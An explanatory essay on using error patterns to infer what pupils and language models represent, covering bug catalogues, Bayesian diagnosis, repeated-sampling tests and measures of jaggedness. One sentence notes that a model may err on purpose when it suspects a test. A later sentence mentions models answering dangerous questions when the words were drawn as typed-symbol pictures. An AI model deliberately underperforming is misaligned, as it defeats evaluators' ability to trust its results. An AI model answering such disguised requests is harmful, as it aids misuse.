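# Inferring what an AI system represents from its errors

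## Why people's mistakes show what they believe

Error analysis means using someone's mistakes to work out what they believe or what procedure they are following. Teachers do it when they mark homework. In the 1970s cognitive psychologists formalized it with catalogues of mistaken rules and computer programs that match a pupil's answers against them. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a model gets one kind of question wrong in a regular way, the pattern may reveal how the model represents the subject. That conclusion rests on assumptions that people seldom notice when they judge one another, because the assumptions mostly hold for people.

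Arithmetic gives the clearest case. Suppose a pupil answers 352 − 168 with 216, where the right answer is 184. The pupil may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, regardless of which is on top. The columns then give 8 − 2 = 6, 6 − 5 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which makes 216. This rule also predicts the pupil's answer to every other subtraction problem, so a teacher can check the guess by setting a few more. A different faulty rule would have produced a different answer. A pupil who borrows a ten when the top digit is too small, but forgets to reduce the next column by one, computes 12 − 8, 15 − 6 and 3 − 1, and writes 294.

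| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing the next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 − 168 | 184 | 216 | 294 |
| 704 − 256 | 448 | 552 | 558 |
| 431 − 215 | 216 | 224 | 226 |
| 62 − 37 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 586 − 243 | 343 | 343 | 343 |

Some problems are much more informative than others. Subtracting 243 from 586 requires no borrowing, so a pupil with either faulty rule gets it right and the teacher doesn't learn that anything is wrong. Both rules give 35 for 62 − 37, so that answer reveals a mistake but not which rule caused it.

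### Bugs and balance scales

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton made this kind of reasoning precise in 1978, using the metaphor of a "bug" from programming. According to VanLehn's *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (1987), they wrote out the correct subtraction procedure formally and then made small changes to it, such as deleting a rule. Each change is a bug, and the altered procedure produces a complete set of answers to any test. If a pupil has the bug and makes no careless slips, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5, the pupil's answers match the altered procedure's digit for digit. A bug therefore describes a systematic error, one that recurs predictably across a class of questions, unlike a one-off slip.

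An example from VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, shows the gain over ordinary marking. A teacher might say that a pupil has trouble borrowing across a zero, which implies that the pupil will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. The corresponding bug, in which the pupil skips the step that turns the zero into a nine, also implies that the wrong answer will be 98. There are hundreds of ways to get 305 − 117 wrong, so correctly predicting the answer is far stronger evidence than correctly predicting that the pupil will fail. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, credited a pupil with a bug only if the bug generated the pupil's answers to an entire test, which made a coincidental match unlikely.

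The catalogue of bugs grew large. Orey's *Error Patterns* (1987) counts 110 single-step bugs and 20 compound ones in the library behind Debuggy, Burton's diagnostic program, and traces the library to 1,325 pupils who took a 15-item subtraction test. VanLehn reports 76 bugs that Debuggy found in the work of several thousand pupils. The counts vary with the date and with what each author counts as a separate bug. Other groups found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

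Robert Siegler, a developmental psychologist, used a similar method in studies from 1976 and 1981, on a task for which children had no written procedure. A child looks at a balance scale with weights at various distances from the pivot and predicts which side will go down, or whether the scale will balance. Siegler proposed four increasingly sophisticated rules that children might use. A child using Rule I looks only at the weights. A child using Rule II also looks at distance, but only when the weights are equal. A child using Rule III always considers both, but has to guess when they favor opposite sides. A child using Rule IV, the correct rule, multiplies weight by distance. Siegler then chose problems on which the rules give different answers. In a "conflict" problem, one side has more weight and the other has its weight further out. The heavier side may go down, or the side with the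 greater distance, or neither.

| Type of problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same distances | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights differ, distances equal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distances differ, weights equal | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict, heavier side goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, side with greater distance goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
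| Conflict, scale balances | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of correct predictions expected from a child using that rule, with 33% for a blind guess among three outcomes. The fourth row shows that a child who moves from Rule II to Rule III should do worse on these problems, despite understanding more about balance scales. A total score would hide this, but the pattern of right and wrong answers across problem types shows it. Jansen and van der Maas (2002) later tested the theory in *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task*. They gave such problems to 805 people aged 5 to 19 and used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups by their patterns of answers. They found that children did use rules and that children of different ages used different ones, though some did not apply their rule consistently.

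### Pupils whose errors change

That last finding had already troubled researchers who studied pupils' subtraction errors. Brown and Burton had compared these errors to bugs in a program, which suggested that a bug would persist until someone fixed it. Then researchers began to see pupils who had one bug on Monday and a different one a couple of days later, with no teaching in between that could explain the change. Brown and VanLehn wrote that they first reacted with "shock and disbelief" and that they had let the metaphor blind them. They came to accept that an error can be systematic without being stable.

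A pupil's errors can also change within a single test. VanLehn reproduces one pupil's paper that shows a bug on three problems, where the pupil borrows without reducing any other column. The pupil then borrows correctly on the next two problems that call for borrowing from a neighbour. On seven later problems, the pupil always takes the borrowed ten from the leftmost column, wherever the borrowing started. A teacher who saw only those seven would have concluded that the pupil firmly believed in borrowing from the leftmost column.

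VanLehn attributes the changing bugs to a constant gap in the pupil's knowledge. Textbooks of the period introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, where the neighbouring column is also the leftmost. A pupil who has learned from such examples can't tell which of the two to borrow from when they differ. Faced with three columns, the pupil gets stuck and improvises by borrowing from the leftmost column, borrowing from the neighbour, or skipping the step. Each improvisation looks like a separate bug. The account gains support from having predicted which bugs should turn into which others before anyone had found the pattern in the data.

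The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that such switching is common. Orey notes that an earlier study by Richard Young and Tim O'Shea found a change of procedure on only two test papers out of 51, and Brown and VanLehn mention pupils who kept the same bug for months. But Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and Arnold (1989), in *On the Stability of Students' Rules of Operation for Solving Arithmetic Problems*, had 161 eighth graders answer the same 32 signed-number problems twice, in different orders, and found that pupils applied their rules stably if they had mastered the topic but were often inconsistent if they had not. The inconsistent group is the one whose errors need explaining. Birenbaum, Kelly and Tatsuoka (1992), in *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra*, likewise found many unstable bugs and few stable ones, though a coarser method that places pupils in broader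 states of knowledge gave steadier results. According to Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, the diagnostic programs could not diagnose about half the children they analysed. Inferring what people believe from their errors therefore works well for some pupils and badly for others, even when the skill is simple and the whole test paper is available.

### Representation and misrepresentation

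A pupil can have a stable bug without holding a false belief. VanLehn insists that bugs are a notation for systematic errors, not an explanation of them, and adds that arithmetic procedures mean almost nothing to most pupils, who treat them as rules for manipulating symbols. *A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis* similarly distinguishes procedural bugs from misconceptions, and describes errors that come from misconceptions as violations of the subject's principles. The pupil who wrote 216 might have a false view of what subtraction is, or might have no view and be following a procedure with a step missing. Orey gave five eight-year-olds a written subtraction test, interviewed each of them about the mathematics, and found no clear connection between their error patterns and the understanding they showed in the interviews. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason for caution about inferring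 what pupils believe about numbers from the rules they follow.

"Representation" is a more modest term than "belief". It covers both possibilities, and we can apply it to machines without arguing about whether machines believe things. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system can use in producing its behaviour. Both conditions are needed. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word. They point out that on the loosest usage, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. On that usage, it is hard to make sense of error. Their example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries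 as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, but the person uses it to reach in the wrong direction.

A misrepresentation is a representation that affects behaviour as though things were different from how they are. When a person's hand closes on empty air, some internal state has caused a movement that would have been appropriate if a cup had been there.

The prism glasses also show why we need to distinguish the information a system contains from the information it uses. A state may carry exactly the right information, in a form the rest of the system could easily read, and still not affect what the system does. Behaviour is direct evidence only of the information a system uses. Baker and colleagues describe frogs that hunt worms and, in some studies, just as readily hunt cardboard cutouts with the same general shape and movement. This suggests that the frog's prey-catching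 relies only on features the cutout shares with the worm. The frog's nervous system may still register the difference between cardboard and worm without using it to catch prey. (Even the inference about use fails if frogs rely on a different mechanism when they meet an unnatural object.) Similarly, the pupil who wrote 216 may know, if asked, that nobody can take eight sweets from a pile of two.

### The inference in Bayesian form

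Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, states what the teacher is doing. Let R be a hypothesis about what the pupil represents and E the errors the teacher has seen. Then

P(R | E) ∝ P(E | R) × P(R)

The probability of the representation given the errors is proportional to the probability of the errors given the representation, times the representation's probability before the teacher saw any errors (its "prior").

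As an invented but plausible example, suppose that 10% of a class subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, 5% borrow without reducing the next column, and 85% have the correct procedure. Each student follows their own procedure nine times in ten and slips the rest of the time. The slips are spread evenly over about fifty possible answers, so the probability of any particular slip is 0.002.

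If the teacher knows only that a pupil got 352 − 168 wrong, the evidence is weak. Pupils with either bug almost always miss it, and pupils with the correct procedure miss it a tenth of the time. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its chance of producing a wrong answer gives 0.10, 0.05 and 0.085, which puts the smaller-from-larger rule at about 43%. If the teacher also sees that the answer was 216, the products become 0.10 × 0.9, 0.05 × 0.002 and 0.85 × 0.002, and the probability of the smaller-from-larger rule rises to 98%. The answer 35 to 62 − 37 is less helpful because both bugs produce it. Their probabilities stay in the two-to-one ratio they started with, at roughly 66% and 33%.

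Sometimes no problem can distinguish between two hypotheses. VanLehn's 1983 report describes two procedures for borrowing across a row of zeros, one that calls itself repeatedly and another that loops to the left and then loops back. Both leave the same scratch marks on the page, so VanLehn had to choose between them by arguing from how pupils learn. In Bayesian terms, this is an argument about the prior.

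Another weakness of the calculation is that it only ranks the hypotheses on the list. If a tenth of the class share another misunderstanding that also produces 216, the teacher's 98% should have been about 50%, and the teacher could not detect the omission from the arithmetic.

### Three conditions, and why a language model may not meet them

Inferring people's beliefs from their mistakes works, as far as it does, because only a few of the conceivable misunderstandings occur in practice, people respond similarly to similar questions, and the observer has much the same kind of mind and schooling as the person observed. The way developers make language models means that none of these conditions is guaranteed for them.

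A language model is an artificial neural network, made of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. There are billions of these weights. Training consists mostly of prediction. The developers' software gives the network a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings and on tasks whose results a program can check. To produce text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Many current models generate a long passage of working before the answer. Nobody writes a rule for subtraction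 into the model, so whatever procedure it has for subtracting was formed in the weights during training.

People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Brown and VanLehn call procedures "star-bugs" if they are so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no pupil will ever show them. One example is always taking the borrowed ten from the tens column, wherever the borrowing starts. This fits every two-column example in the textbook, but to VanLehn's knowledge no child has ever done it. After several thousand test papers, researchers were finding almost no new subtraction bugs. Pupils in different places also make the same mistakes. *An Analysis of Middle-School Math Errors Across Schools* reports a question with the answer 130 to which about 35% of pupils at each of three schools replied 126, roughly half of all those who got it wrong. The agreement has limits, since the same article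 quotes an earlier comparison of three groups that found surprisingly little overlap in the rules behind their errors. Because the real misunderstandings are few, a teacher can list them, and a short test can serve as what later work calls a keystone set, a smallest set of questions that only a person who has understood the concept would answer entirely correctly. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model. Training selects for whatever predicts text well, and a procedure that every diagnostician would consider absurd in a child might do that well enough. Any inference about what a model represents could therefore be missing a hypothesis, like the one that turned 98% into 50%.

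A fifteen-item test shows how a pupil subtracts in general only if the pupil would treat similar problems in the same way. This is the smoothness assumption: a system that answers one question rightly or wrongly will do the same on questions that people regard as similar. Even pupils seem to break it on problems such as 305 − 117 and 315 − 117, but there the zero explains the difference, and any teacher would think to look at it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger case, in which Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when the answer was 29. No misunderstanding of counting would produce that difference. The likely reason is that "30" appears more often in text than "29", and McCoy and colleagues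 had predicted such an effect by considering what next-token training rewards. GPT-4 is several generations old and the percentages are little guide to current models, but the form of the failure carries over. The errors varied regularly with how often a number appears in writing, which a person testing for an understanding of counting would have had no reason to vary.

Having a similar mind and schooling helps an observer interpret another person's mistakes in a way that is easy to overlook, mostly by supplying a prior over what that person might believe. VanLehn could explain the leftmost-column bug, found in six of a sample of 375 pupils with bugs, because he could read the textbooks and easily imagine how a pupil might generalise from two-column examples. An observer of a language model usually can't do either. The training text is too vast to read, and Ku and colleagues note that for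 many leading systems the companies publish neither the data nor the weights.

Ku and colleagues also describe ways in which models err much as people do. GPT-4's probability judgements broke the rules of probability in patterns that resembled the human ones, and language models, like people, are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion. These errors may sometimes have the same explanation as the human ones, but human writing contains many mistakes, and a model trained on it could reproduce one without having whatever leads a person to make it. Cognitive scientists have also long distinguished between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Ku and colleagues warn that a model's failure may come from the phrasing of the question or the method of testing. A teacher who suspects this of a pupil rewords the question,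 and can usually judge which rewordings should make no difference.

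## Testing whether an error is stable and extends to similar questions

A teacher who isn't sure how to interpret a wrong answer can reword the question or ask a similar one. An observer of a language model can also ask the identical question thirty times, each time in a new conversation with no record of the others. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay on security, Schneier and Sanders (2025) recommend asking a model the same thing repeatedly in slightly different ways, and remark that people wouldn't put up with this.

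A full test has five steps: repeating the question, rewording it, changing the form of the answer, removing demands unrelated to the subject, and then changing the content a little at a time. Each of the first four steps rules out a way a model could answer wrongly without misrepresenting the subject. The fifth shows how far the error extends.

### A worked example

Suppose a model says that 2 March 1900 came four days after 27 February 1900. The correct answer is three days, because 1900 was not a leap year. Years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. One wrong answer shows very little, because the software that runs a model usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The model might give this answer nearly always or only occasionally.

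In thirty new conversations, the model says three days 6 times, four days 22 times and five days twice. It is wrong in 24 cases out of 30, or 80%. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p observed in n trials, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here the formula gives a range of 63% to 90%. (Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.) After a single wrong answer, it would have given 21% to 100%. Thirty repetitions therefore justify saying that the model usually gets this question wrong. The agreement among the wrong answers is just as important. If the 24 errors had been spread over a dozen different numbers, they would suggest only that the model is unreliable at counting days. But 22 of them are the same number, so the error needs a more specific explanation.

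Some tools let the observer turn off random sampling, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Thirty identical answers then count as one observation, because they don't show whether the second most probable token was much less likely or almost as likely.

The observer next tests rewording by writing ten versions of the question that any reader would agree mean the same, and asking each one ten times. Suppose the model answers "four days" 9, 8, 10, 7, 9, 8, 6, 9, 2 and 4 times, or 72 times out of 100. The observer should treat the ten wordings as the sample, because ten answers to one wording are little evidence about other wordings. The average is 7.2 out of ten, with a standard error of 0.8, and the usual interval for a sample of ten runs from 54% to 90%. Putting 72 out of 100 into the Wilson formula would wrongly narrow this to 63% to 80%. The error survives rewording,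 but the observer should look at the two versions that mostly got correct answers. If both ask what kind of year 1900 was, the model may have the right information but fail to use it unless something in the question calls for it.

The answer format can also cause an error. A model that picks "four" from a list of options may favour whichever option comes second. The observer can shuffle the options, then remove them and ask for a number, then ask the model to write out every date in the interval. The written list is the most informative of these tests, because if it includes 29 February 1900, that date is the source of the extra day. A model that lists the dates correctly and still answers "four" has made a counting error unrelated to leap years.

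Incidental demands are whatever a question requires besides the knowledge under test. A common source is tokenisation, the way software cuts text into tokens. A model may receive the word "strawberry" as two or three tokens, so it may miscount the letter r because it never received the letters one by one. Putting spaces between the letters removes most of that difficulty. In the calendar example, a date written as 02/03/1900 could mean 2 March or 3 February, and the software may also cut the digits in an awkward place. Writing the date in words avoids both problems. If the error then disappears, the model had trouble reading the question, and the observer has learned nothing about how it represents the calendar. Removing incidental demands applies the distinction between competence and performance that Ku and colleagues borrow from cognitive science.

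Finally, the observer varies the content by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the year, with twenty repetitions for each.

| Year | Days from 27 February to 2 March | Times the model says "four", out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 4 | 20 |
| 1899 | 3 | 0 |
| 1900 | 3 | 15 |
| 1901 | 3 | 0 |
| 1800 | 3 | 14 |
| 2100 | 3 | 16 |
| 2000 | 4 | 20 |

The error appears in all three century years that are not leap years. It doesn't appear in the two ordinary years, though with no errors in 40 answers, the true error rate there could still be as high as about 9%. These results support a claim about a class of questions, and the smoothness assumption holds within that class. If the model had been right about 1800 and wrong about 2100, the results would have supported only a claim about particular years. The observer might then have checked how often each year appears in writing, since frequency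 is the likely cause of GPT-4's uneven counting.

Without the repetitions, this last step would have been unreliable. If the model errs 75% of the time on each of the three century years, an observer who asks once per year has a 0.75³, or 42%, chance of seeing all three errors. The other 58% of the time, the observer would see at least one correct answer and wrongly conclude that the model treats similar years differently.

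A model may also answer wrongly on purpose, for instance when it suspects a test, and a deliberate error could pass all five steps.

### Random and systematic error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put a number on the difference between errors that agree and errors that scatter. They divide a model's error into bias, its tendency to give one particular wrong answer, and variance, its inconsistency from one attempt to the next:

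error = bias² + variance

They then define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, each summed over all the questions. It ranges from 0, where the model never departs from its average behaviour and so its errors are all consistent, to 1, where all of its error comes from inconsistency.

They calculated this in three ways, one of which uses squared differences and is easy to show with the calendar example. The model's average answer is 0.20 "three", 0.73 "four" and 0.07 "five", while the correct answer is 1, 0 and 0. The squared differences are 0.64, 0.54 and 0.004, so the squared bias is 1.18. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their own average, is 0.42. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total error, 0.42 out of 1.60, or 26%. If the 24 wrong answers had been twelve different numbers, given twice each, the model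 would still score 20% correct with a total error of 1.60, but error-incoherence would be 57%.

Hägele and colleagues took at least thirty samples per question from models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this result, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably less consistent. In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

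These results suggest that the errors most worth interpreting are the ones a model makes on easy questions after little reasoning. After long reasoning, a wrong answer may come from a slip at any of many steps. But the measurements probably overstate how much of the error is random. On two of the multiple-choice tests, the prompt for each sample included a different random set of example questions. If those examples change a model's answers systematically, the calculation still counts the changes as inconsistency.

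A model's individual answers can vary a good deal while its overall pattern of failure stays stable. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses fifty answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model, to every question on six benchmarks (standard tests). It randomly splits each set of fifty into two halves and checks whether the model tends to fail the same questions in both. The lowest correlation between the halves was about 0.85, where 1 would mean that both halves ranked the questions identically. The mix of answers to a question in one half also resembled the mix for that question in the other half more than it resembled the answers to other questions. For this model, then, a question's difficulty is fairly fixed.

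A test of whether an error is stable has to use the same product where the error appeared. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares models accessed through the API, the interface for programmers, with the same models accessed through the public chatbot. Test–retest reliability, or agreement between repeated runs, was usually lower in the chatbot. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it fell from 97.6% to 90.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 95.9% to 77.5% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Failing to reproduce a chatbot error through the API therefore doesn't show that the error was a one-off.

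### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models using both repetition and small variations in the questions. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each containing an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

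The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, on which a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in repeated attempts. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a more lenient measure, which requires only one success in four tries. The gap between the strict and lenient measures was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least reliable.

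Kelly and colleagues rightly present the gap as a lack of reliability, but the figures also show that the errors cluster. Suppose a model gets 97% of answers right and its errors fall at random. If it attempts each of the four variants twice, it needs eight correct answers to pass a family, so it will pass 0.97⁸, or 78%, of the families. With four attempts at each variant, it will pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The best models passed 86%, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families, with the rest almost free of them. The lenient score shows that these models sometimes succeed even in the families where they make most of their errors. A model that sometimes counts the mugs correctly probably has a procedure that works unreliably on certain pictures, rather than a fixed false idea of what counting is.

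The errors were also concentrated by kind, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects. Part of this concentration is expected, because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image. Still, errors were about twice as common on questions with images as on those without, or more if some of the non-visual errors also came from questions with images. Kelly and colleagues found that additional reasoning helped much less with images than with text. That would make sense if the model makes the mistake while taking in the picture, before it starts to reason. An observer can check this by describing the picture in words and asking again.

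The benchmark is a poor measure of how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed. They tried each candidate four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. A question that every model gets right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of passing that filter. They also required that people find the question easy and that a leading model's failure on it seem absurd, so the benchmark collects cases where human expectations of AI are wrong.

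### What people expect after seeing one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, had earlier measured those expectations directly. A person sees how a model f answers one question, x′, and judges how likely the model is to answer another question, x, correctly. Vafa and colleagues write this belief as b(x | x′, f) and call the rule that produces it the "human generalization function". This function is a measurable form of the smoothness assumption, since it describes which questions people treat as evidence about which others.

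In a survey by Vafa and colleagues, people first estimated the chance that a model would get a question right, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs for which they would. The revisions were fairly predictable from the text of the questions. People also seem to read more into a model's errors than into its successes. BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

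Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will reasonably assume that it can do all of mathematics. If the user then asks it equal numbers of questions from the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong. The user of the weaker model sees that it can do only arithmetic, asks it only arithmetic questions, and gets no wrong answers.

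They then tested eight real models by comparing people's expectations with the models' answers. When mistakes and missed opportunities counted equally, the larger models generally matched expectations better, and GPT-4 did best with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes were weighted so heavily that a user would want to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 came last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can make people overconfident. In one of their examples, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked who was playing where in a puzzle about a football team, then failed a puzzle that differed only in the starting positions and which player the question was about.

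The finding about high-stakes mistakes is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The comparison used a sample of 500 pairs of questions and relied on BERT's estimates of what people would think. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. Some of the mismatch persists in current models, though. The best of them still fail about one in seven of the families in Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues built from questions that people would expect a strong model to get right.

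### Whether the errors are scattered

Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, without any clustering by topic, and are just as confident when they are wrong. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. People's mistakes, they argue, cluster at the edge of what they know, so someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing the subject. If they are right about models, an error is almost no evidence of how a model will answer similar questions.

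In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that being good at one thing doesn't predict being good at similar things in AI, as it usually does in people. One piece of evidence is a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, regardless of the kiwis' size. Every model tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

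This shows that the models lacked a skill that their scores on the original problems had seemed to demonstrate. Whether their errors are scattered depends on what the wrong answers were. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis will answer 185. If it also subtracts the irrelevant number in problems about pencils and bus tickets, its error is as regular as a pupil's subtraction bug, and an observer could predict its exact answers. The bug would also have a plausible origin, because nearly every number in a schoolbook problem is needed to solve it. Counting only right and wrong answers would miss this pattern, as it did with pupils.

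"Scattered" can mean that a model's errors are random, or that they are regular but don't follow the topics people use to divide knowledge. The evidence is against the first meaning as a general description. Qwen3-8B had trouble with mostly the same questions in both halves of its answers, and the best models' failures in Humanity's First Exam cluster in certain families and disproportionately involve images. However, the results of Hägele and colleagues support the first meaning for hard problems that take a lot of reasoning, where inconsistency makes up a growing share of the error. The second meaning has better support. GPT-4's errors with the number 29 were regular, but sorting its errors by topic would not have revealed the pattern.

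Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that people show some of the same strange behavior. Small changes in the wording of an opinion poll can greatly change how people respond, so sensitivity to phrasing isn't unique to models. They also note that models tend to guess familiar place names such as "America" when the question is about somewhere more exotic, much as people say the first thing that comes to mind. This kind of error is quite predictable once someone has noticed it.

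### Measures of jaggedness

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, but the word covers several kinds. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists unevenness across tasks, model sizes, amounts of reasoning and levels of difficulty. The kind that matters for inferences from errors is unevenness between questions that seem alike.

The most explicit measure so far is coarser. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compare a model with people on several tasks. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which shows how far the model is above or below typical human performance. They cap extreme values, for example at 3, so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate the index. The standard deviation of the results is the model's "jaggedness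 index". An index of zero means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task.

The worked example uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. People averaged 6.24 on the competition, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, which gives an index of 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both tasks, by 2.29 standard deviations on the competition and 0.47 on the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.91. It improved on both tasks but mainly on the puzzles, so its performance became smoother.

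Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the calculation only to illustrate the method. The index also depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. The human scores in mathematics come from a group that they describe as experts. Compared with the general public, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and its index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01. The index also doesn't show whether a model answers one question correctly and fails its near-duplicate, because both results are averaged into the task score. The difference between the strict and lenient scores in Humanity's First Exam comes closer to measuring that, although it mixes inconsistency between variants with inconsistency between attempts.

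### Whether jaggedness belongs to the model

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric": a model seems jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. Human abilities are uneven too. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd and can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody finds this strange, because everyone else is uneven in the same way. (Whether a model and a person fail the same individual questions is a separate matter, which researchers measure as error consistency.)

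An economic theory of AI use shows how a completely regular system could look jagged from outside. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines all possible questions laid out along a line. The AI knows the correct answers at certain scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a question at x, between known points at a and b, the uncertainty of its estimate is

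σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The AI's expected error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap 2 units long and at 2 in a gap of 8 units. The AI makes the best possible use of what it knows, and its reliability changes gradually along the line, but users are still surprised because they can't see where the known points are.

Users also meet the weak areas more often than they might expect. If gaps of 2 and 8 alternate, the average gap is 5, but 80% of the line lies inside the long gaps. The gap around a randomly chosen question therefore averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. Doubling the number of known points shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 but still leaves 80% of questions in the longer ones, which may be why better models continue to surprise people. Gans offers a theory without measurements of any real model, and real questions don't lie on a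 line. But when two prompts look almost identical and get answers of very different quality, the theory suggests that they are further apart in the model's own arrangement of questions than in ours, provided reliability changes gradually in the model's arrangement.

Adversarial examples are the extreme case. These are inputs, originally images, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network give a completely different answer. The network is therefore sensitive to differences that people do not see. Morris and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Christian Szegedy and others that described such "intrinsic blind spots" in neural networks. Schneier and Sanders mention a similar case in which language models answered dangerous questions when someone drew the words as pictures made of typed symbols.

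Some jaggedness does seem to come from the model itself. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment with a task that the researchers designed, so they knew which intermediate results it required. The network saw a series of boards of numbers and had to predict the next one, using a sum from the current board and information carried over from earlier boards. As it learned to make the predictions, it also learned the sums, but unevenly, and this unevenness explained some but not all of its failures at prediction. This explanation didn't depend on human opinions about which questions are similar. However, the experiment used an artificial task.

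Some inconsistencies are faults in the model, whatever people expect of it. If two wordings of a question mean the same thing, they have the same correct answer, so a model that answers them differently is wrong at least once. When two questions are only similar, such as counting to 29 and counting to 30, logic doesn't require a model to get both right or both wrong. People reasonably expect it to, since the same procedure solves both, but a model that learned from text may not be using that procedure.

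An error that doesn't extend to the questions a person would group with it may still extend to a different group. Mitchell describes a neural network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training photographs. Sorting its false alarms by whether the photograph contained a ruler would have revealed a pattern, while a dermatologist who sorted them by the lesion's size, shape and colour might have found little.

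## Choosing among the misunderstandings that fit the errors

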